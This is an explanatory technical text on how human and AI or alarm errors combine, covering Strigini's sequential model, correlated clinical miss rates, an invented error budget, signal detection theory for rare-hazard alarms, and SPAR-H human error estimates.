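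The extra 1.2 percentage points are the covariance of the two miss rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together from case to case. The probability that the reader and the machine both miss a tumour is the product of their average miss rates plus this covariance. If the machine did best on the tumours that readers find hardest, the covariance would be negative, and even a machine with a mediocre average miss rate could be very useful.

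### The sequential model

In the sequential model, the reader looks at the films and the marks together, and the marks may influence any part of the reader's work. The model divides cases by whether the machine was right:

P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine right) × P(machine right) + P(person fails | machine wrong) × P(machine wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". If m is the chance that the machine is wrong, and h_r and h_w are the chances that the person fails after right and wrong output, the formula becomes (1 − m)h_r + m·h_w. The machine's output is either right or wrong in every case, so the formula holds however the marks influence the reader, and it doesn't require independence. But researchers have to measure h_r and h_w on people who are using the machine.

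Strigini and colleagues define the importance index as t = h_w − h_r, where h_w is the probability that the person fails when the machine is wrong and h_r is the probability that the person fails when it is right. If the machine is wrong with probability m, the person's failure rate is h_r + m·t. If t is 1, the person is right exactly when the machine is right. If t is 0, the person fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong, so a more accurate machine would not change the person's failure rate.

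The formula also implies that the person still fails at the rate h_r even if m falls to zero. Improving the machine cannot lower this floor, so the designer would have to help people use correct output better, for instance through training or a clearer display.

The index compares two groups of aided decisions, so it does not measure the benefit of having the software. Readers who distrust the software and ignore every mark have an index of 0, but they may still do worse than they would without it if the marks distract them.

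### Easy and difficult cases

The sequential model can also give misleading results if an analyst applies it only to averages. Strigini and colleagues show this with made-up, realistically sized figures for two classes of mammogram.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine wrong (m) | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the machine is right (h_r) | 14% | 40% |
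| Reader fails when the machine is wrong (h_w) | 18% | 90% |
| Importance index (t) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader fails overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

In the field, where 10% of cases are difficult, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605, or 0.189. In a trial where 20% of cases are difficult, it is 0.235, even though the readers and the machine perform the same on each class of case.

The designers then consider making the machine ten times less likely to miss a tumour in one of the two classes. Making this improvement on difficult cases lowers the field failure rate from 0.189 to 0.171. Easy cases are nine times as common, but the same improvement on them lowers the rate only to 0.187, because the reader does almost as well on easy cases when the machine is wrong as when it is right. Even a perfect machine would leave the rate at 0.166, the average of h_r over the two classes.

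A designer who pooled all the field cases would overestimate the benefit of improving the machine on easy cases. Across both classes, the reader fails on 15.7% of cases when the machine is right and on 46.4% when it is wrong, which gives an index of about 0.31. Using that index, the designer would expect the improvement to reduce the failure rate to 17.2%, but it falls only to 18.7%. The pooled index is high mainly because the machine's misses are concentrated in difficult cases, where readers do badly anyway. Strigini and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise within any class that mixes easier and harder cases, and that detecting it may take a larger trial.

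The sequential model also needs a covariance term. The average value of m in the field is 0.104 and the average index t is 0.086. Adding their product, 0.009, to the floor of 0.166 gives 0.175, which is 0.014 too low. The difference is the covariance of m and t, which is positive because the machine is wrong most often on the cases where the reader depends on it most. An analyst can avoid this correction by measuring h_w on cases the machine gets wrong, in the proportions in which they occur in the field.

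### Multiplying human and AI miss rates

Some recent work still multiplies the person's miss rate by the AI's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) responds to a test of how well AI models identify laboratory hazards. The test's developers had judged the models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour argues that a weak AI can be useful as a second check on a person. If the person spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 60%, the calculation gives a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the share of hazards caught rises from 80% to 92%. For a tired person who spots only half and an AI that spots 70%, it gives a joint miss rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15%.

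A weak second check can help, but how much it helps depends on how often the person and the AI miss the same hazards. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%, the rate at which both miss a hazard is 0.08 plus the covariance of their misses, which could be anything from 0 to 0.20 in total. If the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the covariance is 0.12 and the AI adds nothing.

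Radpour expects the person's and the model's errors to be largely uncorrelated because a language model doesn't get tired or grow used to a danger after months of routine. This is a good reason to expect the model to catch the person's lapses of attention, but it doesn't apply to hazards that are hard for both to identify, such as an unlabelled chemical.

The multiplication also requires people to act on every correct warning, so that h_r is zero, and to search as carefully as if they were alone, so that h_w stays at 0.2. If they instead fail on 5% of hazards after a correct warning and on 30% of hazards the AI misses, the joint failure rate is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the gain shrinks from 12 percentage points to 5. With h_r still at 0.05, the gain would disappear if h_w reached 0.425. Radpour acknowledges that people may ignore the AI or rely on it too much, and calls for tests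 that measure these effects and the correlation of errors, but the 8% figure includes none of them.

### How far human and machine errors overlap

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate people write several versions and using the majority output. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and found that the programs were individually very reliable, but that more than one failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, and that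 the arguments for it are too weak to justify accepting it without experimental evidence.

Similar data now exist for people and AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical datasets in which clinicians recorded their own judgement, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The published counts can be used to compare how often the clinician and the AI were both wrong with the product of their separate error rates.

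| Task | Clinician wrong alone | AI wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 23.7% | 19.8% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 40.7% | 30.0% | 12.2% | 20.1% |
| Spinal X-rays | 21.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 27.0% | 16.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 22.3% | 19.2% | 4.3% | 10.3% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 17.4% | 20.0% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
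| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 23.1% | 27.1% | 6.3% | 13.0% |

The overlap is larger than independence predicts in all seven rows, but the size of the excess varies greatly. For spinal X-rays, it is less than one case in 288, so those data are consistent with independence. Five of the studies, all but those on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used a simulated AI, so their overlap presumably depends on which cases the researchers chose for it to get wrong. The colorectal study is probably the best evidence in the table, because it used a real AI tool and had 21 endoscopists judge 504 video clips. The endoscopist and the AI were wrong on the same clip about twice as often as the product of their error rates predicts. The counts include false alarms as well as missed disease.

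The colorectal data also show why an unaided error rate is a poor substitute for h_w. Working alone, the endoscopists were wrong on 23% of all judgements. On the clips that the AI got wrong, they were wrong 48% of the time before seeing its advice and 58% of the time after. Of the 35-percentage-point difference between 23% and 58%, about 25 points therefore came from the difficulty of the clips and about 10 from the advice.

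*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in a different kind of work. People and AI models answered 3,957 questions, which included checking facts and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The researchers took the most common answer from each group of three people. The groups were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and the AI on 34.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 13%. Both were wrong on 22%, so the covariance, which the researchers call excess joint error, was about 9 percentage points.

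Shi and colleagues also compared the people with a second AI model. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, against 0.41 for a person and a model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. A second model would therefore have been a less independent check than a group of people. However, people's errors were more like the model's when they had AI assistance. On questions the model got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without assistance and 20.6% with one form of AI assistance, but the groups were made up of different people who were not assigned at random.

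*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 2,033 breast cancers in southern Denmark. Radiologists missed 27.4% of them at screening, and an AI system missed 36.4% at one setting. If these misses were independent, both would have missed about 10% of the cancers, but both missed about 21%. British results also suggest that AI tends to miss the cancers that radiologists miss. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system found 54.1% of cancers overall but only 25.0% of interval cancers, which are discovered between screenings. A better detector or a more careful reader could probably reduce the overlap less than these figures suggest, because some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening.

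Research on people working with AI still commonly assumes that the person's errors and the model's errors are independent. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) makes this assumption for easy cases, on the grounds that human mistakes there are mostly random slips. The paper acknowledges that the assumption fails if people and the model both have trouble with the same groups of patients or the same flaws in an image. It also assumes only that errors are independent once the true answer is known, which is not enough to remove the effect of difficulty, since two patients may both have cancer while only one has a tumour that is easy to see.

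Users of an adviser, like analysts, can wrongly assume that errors are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models "correlation neglect", in which a person treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation even though both relied on overlapping evidence. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the AI always makes the same errors as the doctor, its agreement adds no information, so the chance is still 80%. A doctor who believes it is 94% may skip a further test that would have found an error.

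### An invented error budget

The safety consultancy Adelard worked backwards from harm to set a reliability requirement for a program that advises on dust explosions. It used a fault tree and data from reported explosions to choose the program's safety integrity level, a grade of required reliability. The sequential model makes it possible to work backwards from harm to requirements for all three sources of error at once. The budget below uses invented numbers for a hypothetical system.

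Harm per hour = λ[(1 − m)h_r + m·h_w] + f·g

The terms and their values are:

- λ is the number of hazards per hour. It is 0.01, or one every 100 hours.
- m is the chance that the adviser is wrong or silent when a hazard occurs. This is the number the designer needs to find.
- h_r is the chance that the person fails after right advice, including by misreading it. It is 0.002.
- h_w is the chance that the person fails after wrong advice or silence. It is 0.3.
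- f is the number of alerts per hour without a hazard, whether false or nuisance. It is 0.05, or one every 20 hours.
- g is the chance that such an alert does harm. It is 0.0004.

The quantitative safety objective is 10⁻⁴ harmful events per hour, or 10 in 100,000 hours. A person who fails on one hazard in ten without an adviser would have 100 harmful events in the same period, so the person and adviser together must fail at most one-tenth as often.

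Unneeded alerts account for f·g = 0.05 × 0.0004 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of the allowed failure rate, which leaves 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for real hazards. Dividing this by λ gives the highest acceptable failure rate per hazard, 0.008. Solving (1 − m) × 0.002 + m × 0.3 = 0.008 gives m = 0.006 ÷ 0.298, or about 0.020, so the adviser can be wrong or silent on at most about one hazard in 50.

| Source of harm | Term | Harmful events per 100,000 hours |
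|---|---|---|
| Misleading output | λ·m·h_w | 6 |
| Failure after right advice, including misreading | λ(1 − m)h_r | 2 |
| Unneeded alerts | f·g | 2 |
| Total | | 10 |

The result depends heavily on h_w. If people fail on 60% of the hazards that the adviser gets wrong, m can be at most about 0.010, so the adviser has to be twice as reliable. A designer with no data on aided users might use the unaided failure rate of 0.1 for h_w and conclude that m can be as high as 0.061. An adviser built to that figure will allow about 22 harmful events in 100,000 hours if h_w is really 0.3, which is more than twice the limit, and about 41 if h_w is 0.6.

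A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) helps show how an unaided error rate of 0.1 can become 0.3 when the AI's advice is wrong. The formula uses separate rates for how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. If a person would handle 90% of hazards correctly alone, but abandons a correct judgement 22% of the time when the advice is wrong, they succeed on 0.9 × 0.78, or about 70%, of the hazards where the advice is wrong. If they abandon it 56% of the time, they succeed on only about 40%. However, the formula treats the person's unaided errors as independent of the AI's. If both have trouble with the same hazards, h_w will be higher still.

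Even if the adviser never misses a hazard, this budget includes at least 4 harmful events in 100,000 hours. If the limit were 3, even a perfect detector would not meet it, and the designer would first have to reduce misreading or unneeded alerts. If h_r were 0.008 instead of 0.002, failures after right advice would use up the whole allowance for real hazards, and m would have to be zero.

### Why the terms are coupled

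A designer often can't adjust one term of the formula without changing the others. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues describe several of these links in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), drawing mostly on their work on mammogram software. A detector that finds more tumours usually marks more healthy tissue too. Like needless cockpit alerts, these false marks take up the reader's time, leaving less to search the rest of the image, and can lead the reader to dismiss a correct mark. A lower m can therefore raise both f and h_r.

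Better detection can also raise h_w. Readers learn from experience that an unmarked area is usually healthy, so they search it less closely. A screening programme can also recall only a limited number of patients. If the marks lead to more recalls, readers may start to require stronger evidence before recalling someone whose films have no mark. Alberdi and colleagues stress that these can be sensible responses to a useful tool, and that readers' decisions can suffer even if they don't trust the tool. Training against complacency therefore won't remove all of these effects.

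In the invented budget, suppose the designer halves m from 0.02 to 0.01 by making the detector more sensitive, and the rate of unneeded alerts doubles to 0.1 per hour. If people behave as before, harmful events fall from 10 to 9 per 100,000 hours. But if the extra alerts cause people to fail after correct advice just over 0.3% of the time instead of 0.2%, the total returns to 10. Similarly, if m halves but people rely on the adviser so much more that h_w doubles, misleading outputs cause as much harm as before.

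h_w can also rise without anyone changing their behaviour. In the field example from Strigini and colleagues, readers fail on 46% of the cases that the machine gets wrong. After the tenfold improvement on easy cases, that figure rises to 80%, because most of the machine's remaining errors are on difficult cases. A designer who removes a detector's easiest mistakes should therefore measure h_w again.

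Changes to the display can move h_r and h_w in opposite directions. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. A richer interface raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. People followed more of the advice without getting better at telling good from bad. The richer interface is worthwhile if the adviser is usually right and both kinds of failure are equally harmful, but a designer who counted only the gain in h_r would overestimate the benefit.

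As the adviser improves, the person also has fewer errors to correct. The person and adviser together do better than the adviser alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if m(1 − h_w) is greater than (1 − m)h_r. In the knee MRI data from Campagner and colleagues, the radiologists' final decisions were right in 203 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 249 cases where the AI was right. Their decisions were therefore less accurate than the AI's answers, and the same happened in three of the other six studies. In the invented budget, the person corrects 1.4% of the adviser's outputs and introduces errors into 0.2%, so keeping a person in charge reduces harm from real hazards.

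An adviser that lowers the average risk may still raise the risk for some people. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a medical aid could help the average patient but harm patients of a certain age or ethnic group, or improve most doctors' decisions but worsen those of a few. To check for this, an engineer has to calculate the budget separately for each group, using that group's values of m, h_r and h_w.

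## Why alerts for rare hazards are mostly false

The adviser in the invented budget misses only one hazard in 50, but it gives five unneeded alerts for every hazard that occurs. Some real alarms do far worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large site where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real cyberattack. Poor detectors only partly explain such rates, because even an excellent detector gives mostly unneeded alerts if the hazard is rare enough.

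### One threshold, two kinds of error

Signal detection theory describes how a machine or a person tells a hazard from ordinary conditions when the evidence is uncertain. According to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, it grew out of work on radar and communications equipment, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s.

The theory treats the evidence as a single score. A terrain warning, for example, might combine height, speed and the stored map into one number that rises as a collision becomes more likely. Scores vary among safe situations because sensors are imperfect and some safe approaches look dangerous. Scores for hazardous situations also vary, but around a higher average. On a graph, the two sets of scores form overlapping bell curves.

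The designer chooses a threshold, and the alarm sounds whenever the score is above it. The hit rate (H) is the share of hazards that set off the alarm, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of safe situations that set off the alarm. A "false alarm" here is any alert without a hazard, which includes what aviation calls false alerts and nuisance alerts.

Because the curves overlap, a lower threshold catches more hazards but also sets off more false alarms. A higher threshold does the opposite. To reduce both errors, the designer has to move the curves apart, for instance with a better sensor. If the curves have the same width, the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is

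d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of 2.33 + 2.33, or about 4.65.

### From accuracy to positive predictive value

Suppose this detector assesses 100,000 situations, of which one in 1,000 is hazardous. It sounds for 99 of the 100 hazards and for 1% of the 99,900 safe situations, which is 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

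The same count gives the general formula, which is a form of Bayes' rule. If p is the base rate, the share of situations that are hazardous, then

positive predictive value = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Catching the last 1% of hazards would barely change the share of alerts that are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1%. The table shows what happens if the designer reaches that rate by moving the threshold alone.

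| Hazards missed | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 6% | 0.09% | 50% |
| 13% | 0.02% | 80% |

Common accuracy measures can hide this problem. One is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen safe situation. The detector in the table has an AUC of about 0.9995, where 1 is perfect, at all of these thresholds. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds the same problem in tools that flag defendants as at high risk of violence. The main validation studies usually report the AUC but rarely the positive predictive value at the threshold in use.

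*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors also confuse the share of cancers a test detects with the share of positive results that are correct. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and mammography detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Doctors asked for that last figure often answer 80%.

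A learned component can make a similar mistake if its training data contain too many hazards. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, and it learns to report a 90% probability of disease for a certain kind of image, which is correct for the training data. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the true probability for the same image is about 8%. The developer can correct for this only if they know the clinic's base rate. In an online experiment, von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue. When the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases, people were worse at judging when to rely on it, and the AI's bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

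### Designing an alarm from its predictive value

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. They argued that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate could be ineffective, because crashes are so rare that only a small proportion of its warnings would be real. Experience with other technologies had also shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

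A designer can therefore start from the predictive value that users need and work backwards. If m is the lowest acceptable share of real alerts, the formula above requires

H ÷ F ≥ [m ÷ (1 − m)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

For half of the alerts to be true (m = 50%) when the hazard is present in one of 1,000 situations, the hit rate must be 999 times the false-alarm rate. The designer finds the threshold that gives this ratio and then checks the miss rate, which in the table rises from 1% to 6%. If 6% is too high, no threshold can meet both targets, and the detector itself has to improve. Keeping misses at 1% at this ratio would require a d′ of about 5.4.

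This method is sensitive to errors in the estimated base rate. If the hazard is ten times rarer than the designer assumed, the alarm designed to be right 50% of the time will be right only 9% of the time. The share of alerts that help is lower still, since a driver who has already seen the car ahead and started to brake gains nothing from a correct warning.

It is also hard to say how high the predictive value should be. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) uses a standard cost-based rule. If correct decisions cost nothing, a person should act when the probability of a hazard is at least the cost of a needless action divided by the combined cost of a needless action and a miss. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless action, the cut-off is 1%. By that rule, people should act on every alert from an alarm that is right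 9% of the time, though in practice they may not.

### The alarm and the operator as a pair

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models the alarm and the operator as two detectors in series. When the alarm sounds, the operator examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. The two detectors receive noisy, partly correlated versions of the evidence. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best hit and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. In the model, this threshold did not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together. Their joint performance depended strongly on how the threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring.

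A second detector that checks the first one's alerts removes false alarms but also dismisses some correct alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models an automated system that detects 98.4% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 14.3% of harmless events. If an analyst reviews every alert and recognises 90% of the real ones, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5%. If analysts have time to review only 12% of the alerts, detection is 97.1% and the false-alarm rate is 12.6%.

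These figures hold the analyst's accuracy constant. Choosing a threshold becomes harder if people respond less to alerts that are usually wrong. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) examines this problem for weather warnings by adding a compliance rate, the probability that someone acts on a warning, to the usual comparison of costs and losses.

The same idea applies to the detector in the earlier table. The figures below are total losses over 1,000 situations, counting a missed hazard as 1,000 units and a false alarm as 1. The shares of alerts acted on are invented. An ignored alert for a real hazard counts as a miss, and the operator is assumed to find no hazards without an alert.

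| Share of alerts that are real | Cost if every alert is acted on | Share acted on | Cost with this operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 60 | 50% | 559 |
| 9% | 20 | 80% | 218 |
| 50% | 62 | 98% | 81 |
| 80% | 128 | 99% | 137 |

The setting that is best for the alarm alone catches 99% of hazards, but with this operator it costs nearly three times as much as the setting that catches 94%. A different operator could reverse the result. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots detected conflicts better with an alarm that gave four false alerts for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. However, about 70% of the first alarm's alerts were real, because about half of the aircraft in the experiment were on conflicting paths. They advise caution in applying the result to alarms for very rare events.

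The best threshold may also differ from person to person. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021), 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker. On the easier passages, a more sensitive setting reduced the more able participants' errors by 30%, but the better setting depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the passage. Letting users choose the setting might not solve this, because participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the one that suited them.

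### Compliance and reliance

A warning system also affects what people do while it is silent. Joachim Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions: compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance, the tendency to take no precautions while it is silent. A pilot who climbs as soon as a terrain warning sounds is complying, and one who stops checking the aircraft's height because there has been no warning is relying.

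In principle, people's compliance with alerts should depend on the positive predictive value, and their reliance on silence should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences during which there is no hazard. Lowering the threshold should therefore make people comply less with alerts and rely more on silence. In the sequential model, weak compliance raises h_r, the chance of failing after correct output, and strong reliance raises h_w, the chance of failing when the adviser is wrong or silent.

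People can't easily learn from experience how much to rely on an alarm's silence. If a hazard occurs in one of 1,000 situations, an alarm that misses half of all hazards and has a 1% false-alarm rate still has a negative predictive value of 99.95%. This means that 99.95% of situations are safe when the alarm is silent, compared with 99.9% of situations overall. A user could work with a very poor detector for months without seeing it miss a hazard, but would notice its false alarms within days.

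The two tendencies are also partly linked. In an experiment that Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler describe in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, people gave no weight to an all-clear that was right 90% of the time if the same system's alerts were right only 75% of the time. Too many false alarms can therefore lead people to disregard a system's all-clears as well as its alerts.

### Ways to write a nuisance limit

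A specification can limit unneeded alerts in several ways that are not interchangeable. Suppose the detector, which catches 99% of hazards and raises false alarms in 1% of safe situations, assesses 100 situations an hour in each of two places. One situation in 1,000 is hazardous in the busy place, and one in 10,000 in the quiet place.

| Measure | Busy place | Quiet place | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
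| False alarms per hour | 1 | 1 | Whether any alerts are real |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 1% | How often the alarm interrupts people |
| False alarms per real hazard | 10 | 100 | How often hazards, and so interruptions, occur |

None of these measures includes misses, so an alarm that sounds only in the most obvious cases could score well on all of them. A nuisance limit therefore needs to be paired with a limit on misses. An hourly limit fits most easily into an error budget, but the share of alerts that are real is the better guide to compliance, so a designer probably needs both. In the invented budget, about 16% of alerts are real. If the designer halves the misses and doubles the unneeded alerts, that share falls to 9%.

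A false-alarm percentage means little without the unit it refers to. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5.3% when the researchers counted short intervals and 10.0% when they counted the longer windows containing them. Neither figure is a rate per hour of driving. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) converts percentages to hourly rates for a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. When false alarms were limited to 1%, 2% and 5% of time windows, the system gave 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour. The test had only about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so the lowest figure rests on six alarms, but false alarms were clearly still frequent at the 1% limit.

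*Determining Required Surveillance Performance for Unmanned Aircraft Sense and Avoid* (Edwards and Mackay, 2018) uses an alert ratio for drones, which is the number of alerts divided by the number of conflicts that would occur without the system. In the paper's simplified model, this equals the distance the system tries to keep between aircraft divided by the distance below which a conflict occurs. If the system tries to keep aircraft 500 feet apart and a conflict means less than 100 feet, it gives five alerts per conflict. The ratio is the same for good and bad sensors, though more of a bad sensor's alerts will be for the wrong aircraft.

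Edwards and Mackay chose this measure partly because it is hard to define a safe situation, in which an alert would be unreasonable. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (2000) that signal detection theory normally avoids this difficulty by assuming that every situation is either a hazard or not. But an aircraft that passes at 110 feet is hardly safer than one that passes at 90. If every alert without a conflict counted as a nuisance, the nuisance rate would look very high, so designers usually use a wider distance to decide which alerts are nuisances, as ICAO does for TCAS.

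### Graded alerts

An alarm with two thresholds can give a caution for weak evidence and a warning for strong evidence. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that 25% of its weakest alerts and 66% of its stronger ones were true. Staff who know this can respond to the stronger alerts first.

For very rare hazards, however, the lower grade of alert may be almost worthless. Suppose the detector in the first table gives a warning above the threshold at which half of the alerts are real, and a caution above the threshold that catches 99% of hazards. Only about one caution in 180 will be real. If an operator learns to ignore the cautions, the system works like an ordinary alarm with a high threshold.

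Experiments with multi-level alerts have given mixed results. Pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments did no better overall with three alert levels than with two, and in one experiment the third level made them worse at a simultaneous steering task. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey compared three- and four-level alarms with alarms that had a single low or high threshold. People told real hazards from false ones better with four levels than with the single low threshold, but they also did better with the single high threshold than with the low one.

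An AI's stated confidence is a finer version of the same idea. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses signal detection theory to separate how often an AI is right from how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Its signal detection model predicts that a less accurate AI can sometimes help people more if its confidence is more informative, and an experiment with visual judgements confirmed this. A designer who selects an adviser by accuracy alone could therefore choose the less helpful one.

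### Several alarms and one operator

False alarms add up across a system even when each alarm meets its own limit. If 20 independent alarms each sound falsely in 1% of situations, at least one will sound falsely in about 18%. A manufacturer could meet the limit for every alarm and still produce a cockpit or hospital ward in which people hear false alarms all day. The limit has to cover all the false alarms an operator hears and then be divided among the individual alarms, as in an error budget.

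*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers of health data who received thousands of alerts a day abandoned the alerts and looked through the data by intuition, guided by things such as the news. The alerts came from many separate data streams with no common scale of priority, so reviewers couldn't tell which mattered most. On a day with few alerts, they also couldn't tell whether conditions were calm or the system was badly adjusted.

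### Signal detection applied to AI advice

When an AI gives advice on every case, the person has to detect which advice is wrong. In the model used by *Beyond AI advice*, a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. The model counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Suppose people accept 80% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, and after a change to the display they accept 90% and 67%. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, is about 0.84 before and after the change, so only their threshold for accepting advice has moved.

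Sorkin and Woods's point about correlated evidence also applies here. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) works out when ignoring this correlation does harm. If the worker gives the AI's evidence full weight, any AI, however weak, improves accuracy as long as no more than half of its evidence overlaps with the worker's. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the decisions worse.

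Base rates limit human oversight too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring of an AI system for problems as a signal detection task. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in 100, and its overseer objects to 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs. Only about 14% of the objections will be justified. If every objection overturned the AI's output, the overseer would introduce about six errors for each one removed.

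## Estimating how often people misread correct advice

The invented error budget assumed that people fail on only 0.2% of hazards after receiving correct advice. Engineers usually look for evidence for such a figure in human reliability analysis, which identifies what people might do wrong in a system and estimates how likely each failure is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) teaches the method to its risk analysts in a course, *Human Reliability Analysis for NMSS* (2011), which traces the field to studies of aircraft weapons systems at Sandia National Laboratory in the 1950s. Nuclear analysts, unlike the FAA, routinely put human error probabilities into fault trees.

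### From THERP to SPAR-H

Most numbers in use go back to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), described in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as finding a gauge, reading it and closing a valve, and looks up an error probability for each step in a table. The analyst then adjusts for working conditions, links between the steps and the chance that someone catches the mistake. If an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 times and a checker overlooks one such mistake in ten, the valve stays wrong once in 1,000 times.

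A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work. SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC published in 2005, derives its basic probabilities from THERP but needs only a worksheet. In its guidance for risk analysts, the NRC lists five steps: classify the task as diagnosis, action or both; rate the conditions; calculate the probability; adjust for dependence; and apply a minimum value.

Diagnosis means working out what is happening and what to do. The nominal human error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, such as pressing the right button. The analyst multiplies these probabilities by eight factors, each of which equals 1 in normal conditions. The table gives their values for diagnosis.

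| Factor | Worse than normal | Better than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 if barely adequate | 0.1 or 0.01 if ample |
| Stress | 2 if high, 5 if extreme | – |
| Complexity | 2 if moderate, 5 if high | 0.1 if the diagnosis is obvious |
| Experience and training | 10 if low | 0.5 if high |
| Procedures | 5 if poor, 20 if incomplete, 50 if missing | 0.5 if based on symptoms |
| Displays and controls | 10 if poor, 50 if missing or misleading | 0.5 if good |
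| Fitness for duty | 5 if degraded | – |
| Work processes | 2 if poor | 0.8 if good |

If the time is inadequate or the person is unfit for duty, the method assumes certain failure.

### A recommendation on a screen

Suppose a screen in a control room correctly recommends starting backup pump B. The operator has to understand the message and then start the pump. Time is barely adequate (×10), the operator is highly trained (×0.5) and the display is good (×0.5). The probability of misunderstanding the message is

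0.01 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

The analyst counts the shortage of time only against the diagnosis, so the probability of starting the wrong pump, or none, is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025. Adding the probability of a diagnosis error gives a total of about 2.5%. This total depends heavily on how the analyst rates the display.

| Display | Multiplier | Misunderstands | Acts wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
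| Good | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| Normal | 1 | 5% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Poor | 10 | 50% | 0.5% | about 50% |

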